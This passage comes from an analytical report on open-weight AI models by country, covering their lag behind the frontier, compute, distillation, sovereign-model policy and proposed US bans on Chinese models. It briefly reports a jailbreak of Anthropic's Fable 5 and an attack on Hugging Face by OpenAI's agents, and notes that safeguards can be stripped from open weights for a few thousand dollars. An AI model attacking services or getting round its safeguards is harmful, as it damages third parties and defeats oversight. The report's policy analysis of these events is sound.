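| Best open-weight model | Command A+ (Cohere) |
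| Release date | 20 May 2026 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Base | Cohere's own by its account; unverified |
| Score | 37 on the Artificial Analysis index, probably version 4.0, in place of an ECI score |
| Lag at release | About 14 to 17 months (estimate) |
| Lag now | About 20 to 24 months |
| Second measure | 13 on a later version of the index, presumably version 5 |

Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+* now gives Cohere's model 13 points. That score is probably from version 5, on which the preview of Mistral Large 4 received 25, about twice as many. Command A+'s launch score was only slightly below the 38 that Mistral's preview received in October, on version 4.3.

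Cohere argues that many large models are tuned for standard benchmarks, while Command A+ is made for the work that companies do. But version 5 of the index includes long office assignments and business automation, which are close to that work, so the model's score of 13 is harder to dismiss than a low score in competition mathematics would be. Command A+ did improve a great deal on its predecessor. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* reports that it scored 85%, up from 37%, on a test of customer service for a telecoms company, and 25%, up from 3%, on a hard test of command-line work.

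### A Canadian company buys into Germany

In April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a language model of its own, announced they were joining forces. VentureBeat calls the deal a merger. Axios says the deal accelerated Europe's push for independence from American companies.

By then, Aleph Alpha had largely stopped competing with the big developers. In February 2025, Kalra's index carried an article on the "silent demise" of Luminous, the company's best-known model. Aleph Alpha still had staff in Germany and experience with German public offices, both valuable to a company that sells private deployments. Command A+, the first model Cohere and Aleph Alpha released after the deal, supports every official EU language, and Cohere mentions the EU's AI Act in its announcement as a reason to want the model.

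For Germany, the deal means giving up some independence to get a better model. A ministry in Berlin can run Command A+ on its own machines without an American cloud, but it relies on a Canadian company for the next version. Germany also has SOOFI, a publicly supported project that trains models from scratch and publishes the weights, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

Command A+ still counts as Canadian, but Germany could now put pressure on the company too, through its German staff and offices.

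### India, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore

Each of these countries has at least one developer that has trained a general model of its own, though not always the one it promotes today:

| Country | Open-weight model | Parameters (active at a time) | Base | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sarvam 105B (Sarvam AI) | 105 billion (about 10 billion) | Own, by the company's account | Apache 2.0 |
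| Israel | Jamba2 Mini (AI21 Labs) | 52 billion (12 billion) | Own, by the company's account | Apache 2.0 |
| Russia | GigaChat 3 Ultra, preview (Sber) | 702 billion (36 billion) | Own, by the company's account | MIT |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 7B, preview (now under Humain) | 7 billion | Own; other ALLaM versions use Llama | Apache 2.0 |
| Singapore | SEA-LION v4 (AI Singapore) | Up to 32 billion | Gemma (Google) or Qwen (Alibaba) | Depends on the base |

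None of the five models has an ECI score that could be used to estimate how far it trails the frontier, and no independent score covers all five, so their lags are unknown. Their developers publish benchmark tables, but each company chose its own tests, settings and rival models.

Sarvam has followed a path much like K2's. India's government chose the company in April 2025 to build a national model and gave it access to thousands of Nvidia chips. A month later, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, which was based on a Mistral model and disappointed people who had expected a fully Indian one. The company then trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch, designed for English and India's main languages, and published them in early 2026. India also supports BharatGen, another project that trains models from scratch and releases their weights.

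AI21 combined attention with state-space layers in March 2024, more than a year before TII did so in Falcon-H1. AI21 alternates the two, with one attention layer for every seven state-space layers, while TII runs them in parallel. AI21's largest open-weight model, Jamba Large 1.7, has 398 billion parameters. Its licence restricts use by big companies, so the smaller Jamba2 Mini is more open. Like Cohere, AI21 sells private deployments to businesses, and its models are general-purpose rather than designed for a particular region.

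Russia's model is by far the largest of the five. Sber, the country's biggest bank, says it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch, using an architecture close to DeepSeek-V3's. No outsider appears to have compared the two models' weights. The state owns most of Sber, and the United States and its allies have sanctioned the bank. The model is free to download and its MIT licence lets anyone use it, but a Western company's lawyers would probably advise against doing so.

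Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chat service in August 2025 using a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM, but did not publish that version's weights. Saudi Arabia has therefore contributed much less to open-weight AI than its plans for data centres would suggest.

SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first small versions from scratch in 2023 and has since built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts SEA-LION among the projects that used Qwen before 2025, apparently because it dates projects by the year they started. The Qwen version came out in November 2025, so the shift toward Chinese bases in 2025 was slightly stronger than the paper's index implies.

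Like Singapore, many countries build on foreign models. Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile all have projects based on Llama, and Morocco has asked Mistral for help with models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, projects like these seemed likely to lose their preferred supplier. Meta has since opened that model, but at 816 billion parameters it is far too big for most of them to retrain. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is a more realistic replacement for Llama.

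Of the models from outside the largest AI powers, Command A+ is probably the easiest for a foreign company to adopt, because it has a permissive licence, an independent score and a supplier that few governments distrust. K2 Think V2 is a better choice for anyone who needs to inspect the training data. Sarvam and AI21 could also sell general models abroad, but buyers would have to test them first. GigaChat may be stronger than any of these, but sanctions would still keep it out of much of the market. ALLaM and SEA-LION are mainly for their own regions, where a good answer in Arabic or Thai can matter more than a high score in English.

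## The countries compared and what keeps them behind

China publishes the open-weight models closest to the frontier, and the United States comes second. France is the only other country whose best open model may be less than a year behind. The table compares the countries and includes scores from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index where they exist.

| Country | Best open-weight model | Weights released | Base | Index score | Lag at release | Lag on 1 December 2026 |
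|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | No outside base known | 47 | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| United States | Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | Own, by Amazon's account | About 40 (estimate) | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | Own, by Mistral's account | 26 | 6 to 11 months | 7 to 12 months |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | By 13 August 2026 | Own, by Motif's account | Unknown | 9 to 12 months | 12 to 16 months |
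| Canada | Command A+ (Cohere) | 20 May 2026 | Own, by Cohere's account | 13 (presumably version 5) | 14 to 17 months | 20 to 24 months |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think V2 (MBZUAI) | 27 January 2026 | K2-V2, MBZUAI's own | Unknown | 13 months or more | 23 months or more |
| Japan, India, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Chinese and American lags come from Raschka, who used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. On that index, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337 and Ergo has 323. The other lags are estimates made by matching each model with one whose date is known, so a difference of a month or two between France and South Korea means little.

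Part of each country's current lag is the time since its last good release. A country with one or two serious developers falls further behind quickly between releases, while China has enough developers that one of them has usually released something new.

Amazon's tests of the leading models broadly support the French position, but not the order of the top two. On a private set of software tasks, Ergo scores 65.4, Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6 and Mistral Large 4 39.4, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scores 85.3. Amazon chose the tasks, so Ergo's lead over Kimi needs confirming on other tests. On AutomationBench-AA, an independent test of office work, Large 4 scores 57.8, compared with 47.3 for GPT-5.5, released six months earlier. France may therefore be less than six months behind at office work, even if it is further behind in general.

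### Computing power

A shortage of chips is the obvious explanation for a lag. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations were used to train many models, and labels each estimate by how confident it is. "Speculative" is the lowest confidence label it gives to a numerical estimate.

| Model | Country | Training operations | Confidence | ECI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | United States | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
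| GPT-5 (closed) | United States | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Confident | 129.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 128.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute is estimated at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of GPT-5's. For pretraining alone, the usual estimate gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Switzerland's Apertus, 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Japan's LLM-jp model and about 10²⁴ for South Korea's Motif 3.

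The size of the final training run is a poor guide to a model's rank. The model's release date matters more, at least for training runs in the range compared here. Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation to train as GPT-5 but scores lower. Mistral Large 2 took over three times as much as Kimi K2.5 but scores 19 points lower, mainly because it is from 2024. Motif 3 took about a sixth as much as Kimi K2.5 and is roughly level with Kimi's successor, K2.6.

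A lab's total stock of chips matters more, because labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. A lab with ten times the chips can try many more training methods before choosing one. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend more on experiments than on final runs, so the training estimates leave out most of the cost of developing their models.

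American export controls keep China short of chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* lists the ways Chinese labs evade the controls, including smuggling chips and renting computing power from foreign cloud companies. Renting became harder in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules for Asian data centres and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases as a result. Chinese-made chips are not yet adequate substitutes. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip does 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and has twice the memory.

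A shortage of chips therefore explains well why Chinese labs trail Anthropic and OpenAI, but it explains the order in the table less well. China leads despite the controls, and Reflection AI finished behind Mistral despite having far more chips. The shortage probably matters for South Korea, because the government promised each team in its contest only about 1,000 chips.

Epoch AI thinks the Chinese labs are unlikely to narrow their gap much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. Meanwhile, American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale, which could widen the gap. The richest labs can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. This speed-up was modest in April 2026, but it could cause labs with less computing power to fall behind on research as well.

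### How followers get by with less computation

The first team to reach a given level of capability uses more computation than the teams that come later. Later teams can use better training data, designs that activate only a small part of the model for each token, and the knowledge that a method works. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls every year.

A little algebra connects this to the lag. Suppose a leading lab uses k times as much computation as its follower, the computation needed for a fixed level falls by a factor of r each year, and the follower's own training runs grow by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's old level after

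t = ln k / (ln r + ln g)

years. If k is 10, r is 3 and the follower's runs don't grow at all, the wait is 25 months. If its runs grow fourfold a year, the wait falls to 11 months.

These round numbers are illustrative. Under the second set of assumptions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's two-month lag would mean Moonshot used about two-thirds as much computation as the leader. If it used much less, either efficiency is improving faster than threefold a year or the company had other help. Benchmarks may also make Kimi look closer to the leader than it is.

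The yearly rate, r, is hard to pin down. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale, and gets results that are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Comparing pairs of models gives far more scattered answers. In each of these pairs from Epoch AI's May 2026 figures, the later model has the higher ECI score:

| Earlier model | Later model | Reduction in computation | Time between releases | Implied yearly rate |
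|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemma 3 27B | 9-fold | 24 months | 3-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8-fold | 6 months | 58-fold |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 86-fold | 7 months | Over 3,000-fold |

The last figure is not credible. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so beating it with much less computation was easier than the ratio suggests, and converting a difference of a few months into a yearly rate magnifies the error. The first pair covers two full years, so its rate is less sensitive to one inefficient model. However, Gemma 3 scores five points higher than GPT-4, so Google may have needed even less computation than Gemma 3 used just to match GPT-4.

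The choice of test also makes a large difference. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on answers from its own R1, the saving in pretraining was several-fold on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a mathematics test. A lab that wants a model for one kind of problem can catch up with relatively little training, but matching a leading model at everything takes much more.

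Some improvements also save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example. A rate of improvement measured on small models can therefore be wrong for large ones, and these improvements help the richest labs most.

### Copied methods and distillation

Labs learn from one another's papers, from employees who change jobs, and from the news that something is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and several other labs had their own within months, some using several times less computation. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and finds that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. One lab jumps ahead at the start of an era, then the others work out how and catch up. The measured lag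 will therefore be longer just after a jump than a year later.

Copying takes time even when the method is public. A new training run might last three months, and the leaders keep improving during that time. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the first closed model to perform as well. Moonshot had almost certainly begun work on Kimi K3.1 Pro before Fable 5.1 came out, so it can't simply have copied Fable 5.1.

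In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) argues that China's open ecosystem lets its labs innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. She describes a loop in which wide use of the models leads to improvements, which attract more users. That may give Chinese labs some advantage, but Mistral, Motif and Anthropic can all read the same papers and examine the same weights. Openness therefore helps explain why so many countries can build a decent model, but it doesn't explain why most of them trail China.

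Distillation is a more direct shortcut. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model on the rest. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, but matching its token probabilities, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer, usually requires access that a rival doesn't have.

Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of text, a surprisingly small amount, are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model. How well the smaller model performs depends on its size. R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA. After training on R1's answers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

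Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have obtained up to 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what the R1 example needed. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs reject the view that distillation explains their progress, but they could hold that position and still have used some of Claude's outputs.

Distillation probably closes part of the gap. Epoch AI thinks it could reduce the computation a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction.

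A threefold saving in computation would cut the wait from 11 months to about six in the earlier example, where a follower has a tenth of the leader's computation. A lab still has to build its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns long tasks mainly by attempting them. Distilled models can also do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other tasks. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best open models were still far behind on the hardest reasoning and coding tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the top three open models scored between 34% and 36%, against 44% for GPT-5.5. Heavy reliance on distillation could explain this pattern, but a shortage of computing power would produce it too.

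In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and closed labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning. These changes provide a better test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with them, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. If it does, it will be difficult to separate the effect of these changes from that of the tighter US rules on renting chips, which were introduced at about the same time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag doesn't contradict the prediction, since Moonshot must have done much of the training before either change.

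Distillation explains less about why the other countries are behind. A Korean or Canadian company can train on the outputs of Kimi or GLM, as Thinking Machines did in California, and the developers usually permit it. Cohere and MBZUAI are still more than slightly behind Moonshot, so distillation is not enough to catch up.

### When a country's best models stay closed

A country's open lag can be much longer than its technical lag, the lag of its best model of any kind. The difference is greatest in the United States. According to Epoch AI, American labs have developed every frontier model since 2023, so the country's technical lag is zero. Its open lag of 5.7 months comes entirely from the gap between the models its labs can build and those they release with open weights.

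Meta's Muse Spark shows how delaying the release of a model's weights adds to its lag. It scored 155.1 on the ECI when Meta released it as a closed model on 8 April 2026, two months after the frontier passed that level on 5 February. No open-weight model in Epoch AI's May table scores higher than 151.6, so Muse Spark would have been the best open-weight model in the world if Meta had released its weights then. Meta published an open version on 15 October. If that version was about as capable as the original, its lag had grown to 8.3 months, three-quarters of which came from the delay between the two releases. According to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*, three Chinese open models were by then ahead of it on a test of command-line work.

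China has had little to gain from opening more of its models. On 20 April 2026, Alibaba released a preview of its closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scores 150.2, and Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. This could change if more companies keep their models closed, as Alibaba has also done with its larger Qwen 4. Tom's Hardware reports that users have not received Qwen 4 especially well.

Most other countries trail in closed models as well as open ones, so publishing the weights of every model would not help them much. Mistral and Cohere already publish their best models. South Korea may be an exception, since LG's newest model is available only as a service, but even publishing that model would probably not bring the country level with China.

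The four explanations therefore apply to different countries. The United States could lead in open models immediately if Anthropic or OpenAI wanted it to. China is short of chips but makes up for much of the shortage with efficient training, quick copying and probably some distillation. France, South Korea, Canada and the UAE can use the same methods as China but have fewer developers working at that scale and, in some cases, far fewer chips.

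### Why governments still pay for models that trail

A government can get the best AI by buying access to an American model, or a good open model by downloading a Chinese one. Paying for a domestic model that is a year behind therefore makes sense mainly as insurance against losing access to both. Until June 2026, the risk of losing access to American models was rather theoretical.

That month, the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos model with heavy safeguards. Someone found a jailbreak within days, and the controls that followed led Anthropic to shut the model off for all users, according to Rhodium Group. The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic was selling a successor by September, but customers had lost access to a model almost overnight for reasons unrelated to them.

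The episode also shows a weakness in measuring lag by release dates. Fable 5 raised the frontier on 9 June, and Ergo's 175-day lag is counted from that day. But while Fable 5 was switched off, the best AI anyone could use was an older model, and the open models were closer to it than the official lag implies.

Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that the European Union stressed the importance of digital sovereignty after the decision. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, said his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", and that it was too early to judge the effect of the controls. Meanwhile, the US government was asking its allies to rely on American technology. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of that effort, announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration supporting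 it, and dismissed digital sovereignty as "synchronized mediocrity".

Helberg's criticism of the quality of most sovereign models is fair. A ministry that replaced Claude with Command A+ would give up almost two years of progress. But allies who followed his advice would be accepting a risk that his government had just made more obvious. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, told Axios that much of the world would now be more inclined, at least on the margin, to choose Chinese open-weight models over American frontier ones.

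Khan's prediction also shows the limits of the case for sovereign models. The June shutdown was a good reason to hold a model's weights, but the country where the model was trained hardly mattered. A French hospital running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines is as safe from an American order as one running Mistral Large 4, and it has the better model. A domestic model becomes more useful if the hospital cannot or will not use a Chinese one, or if Chinese labs stop publishing theirs. In either case, France still needs people who know how to train the next version.

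A trailing model can also be good enough for some tasks. Rhodium Group describes companies that keep expensive frontier models for complex, long-running tasks, use cheap open ones for routine work, and run sensitive jobs on their own machines. A government could divide its work the same way, since using a year-old model would matter little for sorting letters but much more for defending a power grid against hackers who have the latest systems.

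The June restrictions strengthened these arguments, but most of the spending began earlier. Canada promised Cohere its money in December 2024, and South Korea launched its contest in June 2025. When Seoul proposed its much larger frontier programme in the autumn of 2026, officials talked mostly about the advances since Mythos and the need to defend against cyberattacks. A government that fears being cut off may settle for a model a year behind, but defending against attacks by the newest models requires one much closer to the frontier, which costs far more.

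## Which bans have been proposed and what each can reach

By December 2026 Congress had banned DeepSeek's models from the computers of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but most American companies could still download and run any Chinese open-weight model. Politicians had proposed much wider measures, including release bans, use bans and approval rules. Approval rules stop a developer from publishing a model only if the model fails a safety test or the developer skips the test.

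| Type of rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Likely enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Developers under the state's jurisdiction | Publishing the weights | An export control office or AI regulator |
| Use ban | Government agencies, their contractors, or everyone in the country | Buying, hosting or running certain models | Purchasing officers for agencies; trade officials and courts for everyone else |
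| Approval rule | Developers of models above a set size or capability | Publishing without a test, or after failing one | A testing agency that can impose fines |

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied restrictions on open weights in 2024. Its *Policy Approaches* considers outright prohibition, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access while watching for harm. Thinking Machines voluntarily did something similar when it offered Inkling 2 Small only through its own service for a week. A regulator could require a longer delay, but it would lose control once the weights were public.

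NTIA also records a First Amendment objection. Some American courts have treated computer code as speech, and several groups argued that publishing weights is protected in the same way. Other lawyers disagree, and the question appears unsettled. The objection is much weaker against rules about what the government buys, which may be one reason Congress started there.

### The export control that exempted open weights

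The Commerce Department published the first American export control on model weights on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some allies. Published weights were exempt regardless of the model's size.

The department also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, because a foreign government would have little reason to obtain them illicitly. Each stronger open release could therefore have exempted more closed models.

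On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 also applied to a closed model, which Anthropic could switch off.

### Bans on government use

Congress passed its first bans on Chinese models in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, which became law in December 2025. Section 1532 forbids the Pentagon to use or buy AI from DeepSeek or from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), contractors may not use these tools either, though the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research.

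It is less clear which other companies the ban covers. WilmerHale, a law firm, describes it as applying to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. But AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, limits "covered artificial intelligence" to DeepSeek, High-Flyer and associated entities, and puts other companies in a separate category. The narrower reading of the mandatory ban seems more likely, because the Senate has since proposed adding nine Chinese developers by name.

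Two other measures apply only to DeepSeek. Section 6604 of the same act bars it from intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. A Department of Homeland Security order does the same for civilian agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

Bans like these are relatively easy to enforce because an agency can inspect its own computers and write conditions into its contracts. They don't affect a company that does no business with the government.

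### Hawley's import ban

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* is the proposal closest to a general ban on Chinese models. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2025. It would forbid anyone to import AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The Commerce Department would write the rules. Wilful violators would face the criminal penalties in export control law, which go up to 20 years in prison.

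The bill could cover most Chinese software because its definition of AI includes any automated process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", arguably even a spreadsheet.

The ban applies to importing a model, so a company that had downloaded Kimi K3 before the deadline could apparently keep running it. Downloading the next version from a server in China would be illegal. Downloading a copy from an American server is less clearly illegal, because someone else would have imported it.

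Hawley's bill would also forbid exports of AI technology to China, and its section on imports and exports has no exception for published material. People in China can download any model that an American lab posts on a public website. Read literally, the bill could therefore also ban American labs from releasing open-weight models, unless they could keep Chinese users out or Commerce's regulations created an exception.

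Sen. Hawley's bill would also ban joint research with Chinese companies and investment in Chinese AI, according to his office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's entry of the same title still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026.

### The options weighed after Kimi K3

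In July 2026 officials and legislators considered four narrower approaches to Chinese models: procurement limits, the Entity List, sanctions and bans on particular models.

Procurement limits had the fewest legal problems. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* cites two think-tank analysts, Kyle Chan and Daniel Remler, who suggested discouraging government suppliers from using Chinese AI and publishing what officials know about its security risks. Such limits can also affect products sold to private customers, because a company that also sells to the government may not want to maintain two versions.

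The Entity List is a Commerce Department blacklist of foreign organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) cites an Axios report that the department had considered adding several Chinese labs in 2025, and claims this would effectively have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. That probably overstates the list's effect. It mainly restricts the supply of items such as chips to listed companies, and doesn't generally forbid Americans to receive those companies' products.

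The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that Z.ai (Zhipu) is already on the Entity List, yet it has kept publishing its GLM models and people have kept downloading them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not listed any Chinese open-weight developers over distillation.

Sanctions, which Bessent said were an option, could go further by forbidding Americans to pay a Chinese lab or sign contracts with it. They would affect Kimi K3 more than older models, because large companies that sell access to K3 need an agreement with Moonshot. In April Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a law directing the government to identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models and to consider blacklisting and sanctioning them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties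 on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the sanctions would rely on a 1977 emergency powers law.

That law might not allow the president to block the weights themselves. It exempts trade in "informational materials", and courts cited that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok. A file of parameters that anyone can read might qualify, though this appears untested.

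The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on specific models. Such a ban would have to define the model it covers. A list of prohibited files would be easy to evade, because changing a single parameter gives a file a different digital fingerprint. Investigators could instead compare parameters, as developers did in the South Korean disputes, but they would need the suspect model's weights.

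The rule would also have to cover adapted versions. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what would happen to a Chinese model improved by an American startup, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Exempting them would leave an easy way around the ban, but including them would restrict American and European products.

### Safety tests, shutdowns and the Sanders-Casar bill

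Other proposals would ban models based on what they can do. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the government should test open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. The Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models.

Approval rules have a weakness with open-weight models: a model may pass because its safeguards work, and a user can then remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from Z.ai's latest model takes a few thousand dollars of computing power. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. But the provider of a closed model can at least cut off the user. Testers could better address the weakness by removing the safeguards themselves before deciding whether a model passes, much as OpenAI did before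 releasing gpt-oss.

A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme before release. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes open-source publication, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. By Epoch AI's estimates, Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2.5 both fall well below the threshold, so neither would need testing. The bill would apply to some of the largest closed models but miss many open ones that perform better than Llama.

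In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). To shut down an open-weight model, the government would have to find everyone running a copy, whereas it could order OpenAI to switch off a closed one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and they introduced it later that month. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute artificial superintelligence. It would therefore ban both releasing a superintelligent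 model and obtaining one.

Below that level, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Since anyone can retrain an open model, a regulator would have to consider what outsiders might turn it into. The bill would also have a new agency supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, which would be practical only if the agency knew where all the copies were.

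### What was pending in December 2026

Two pending proposals would widen the existing bans on government use. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. Cursor, an American company, could not sell Composer 2 to an agency if it counted as such software because it is built on Kimi.

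Section 1651 of the Senate's version of the 2027 defence act contains a separate ban that would apply to the Pentagon. It names DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that the ban also covers models "substantially derived" from restricted ones through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

Rakuten AI 3.0 would probably be covered because Rakuten built it on DeepSeek's weights. Inkling is a harder case, since Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 only to generate some early training data. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, so the Pentagon would depend largely on developers to disclose what they used.

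On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to Yeni Şafak, they also wanted to stop companies from buying such models with federal cybersecurity grants. The infrastructure proposal would extend use bans to private power and water companies, including any without government contracts.

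| American measure | Date | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on closed weights | January 2025 | Export control that exempts open weights | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| Hawley's bill, S. 321 | January 2025 | Import ban, with research and investment bans | Not enacted |
| Evaluation bill, S. 2938 | September 2025 | Approval rule | Not enacted |
| Sections 1532 and 6604 of the 2026 defence act | December 2025 | Use bans for defence and intelligence | In force |
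| Sanders-Casar bill | September 2026 | Release ban and approval rule | In committee in November |
| China FIREWALL Act | October 2026 | Use ban for federal agencies | Proposed |
| Section 1651 of the 2027 defence bill | 2026 | Wider use ban for the Pentagon | Under negotiation |

Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones without banning them, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

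Most of these bills have little time left. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, and a new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their supporters must reintroduce them. Section 1651 has the best chance of becoming law soon because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, but negotiators can still remove it from the final version.

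### Europe, South Korea and China

The European Union does not require developers to get permission before they publish weights. Its AI Act requires the maker of any general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who use a genuinely open licence and publish the weights and basic information about the model are exempt from some of the paperwork.

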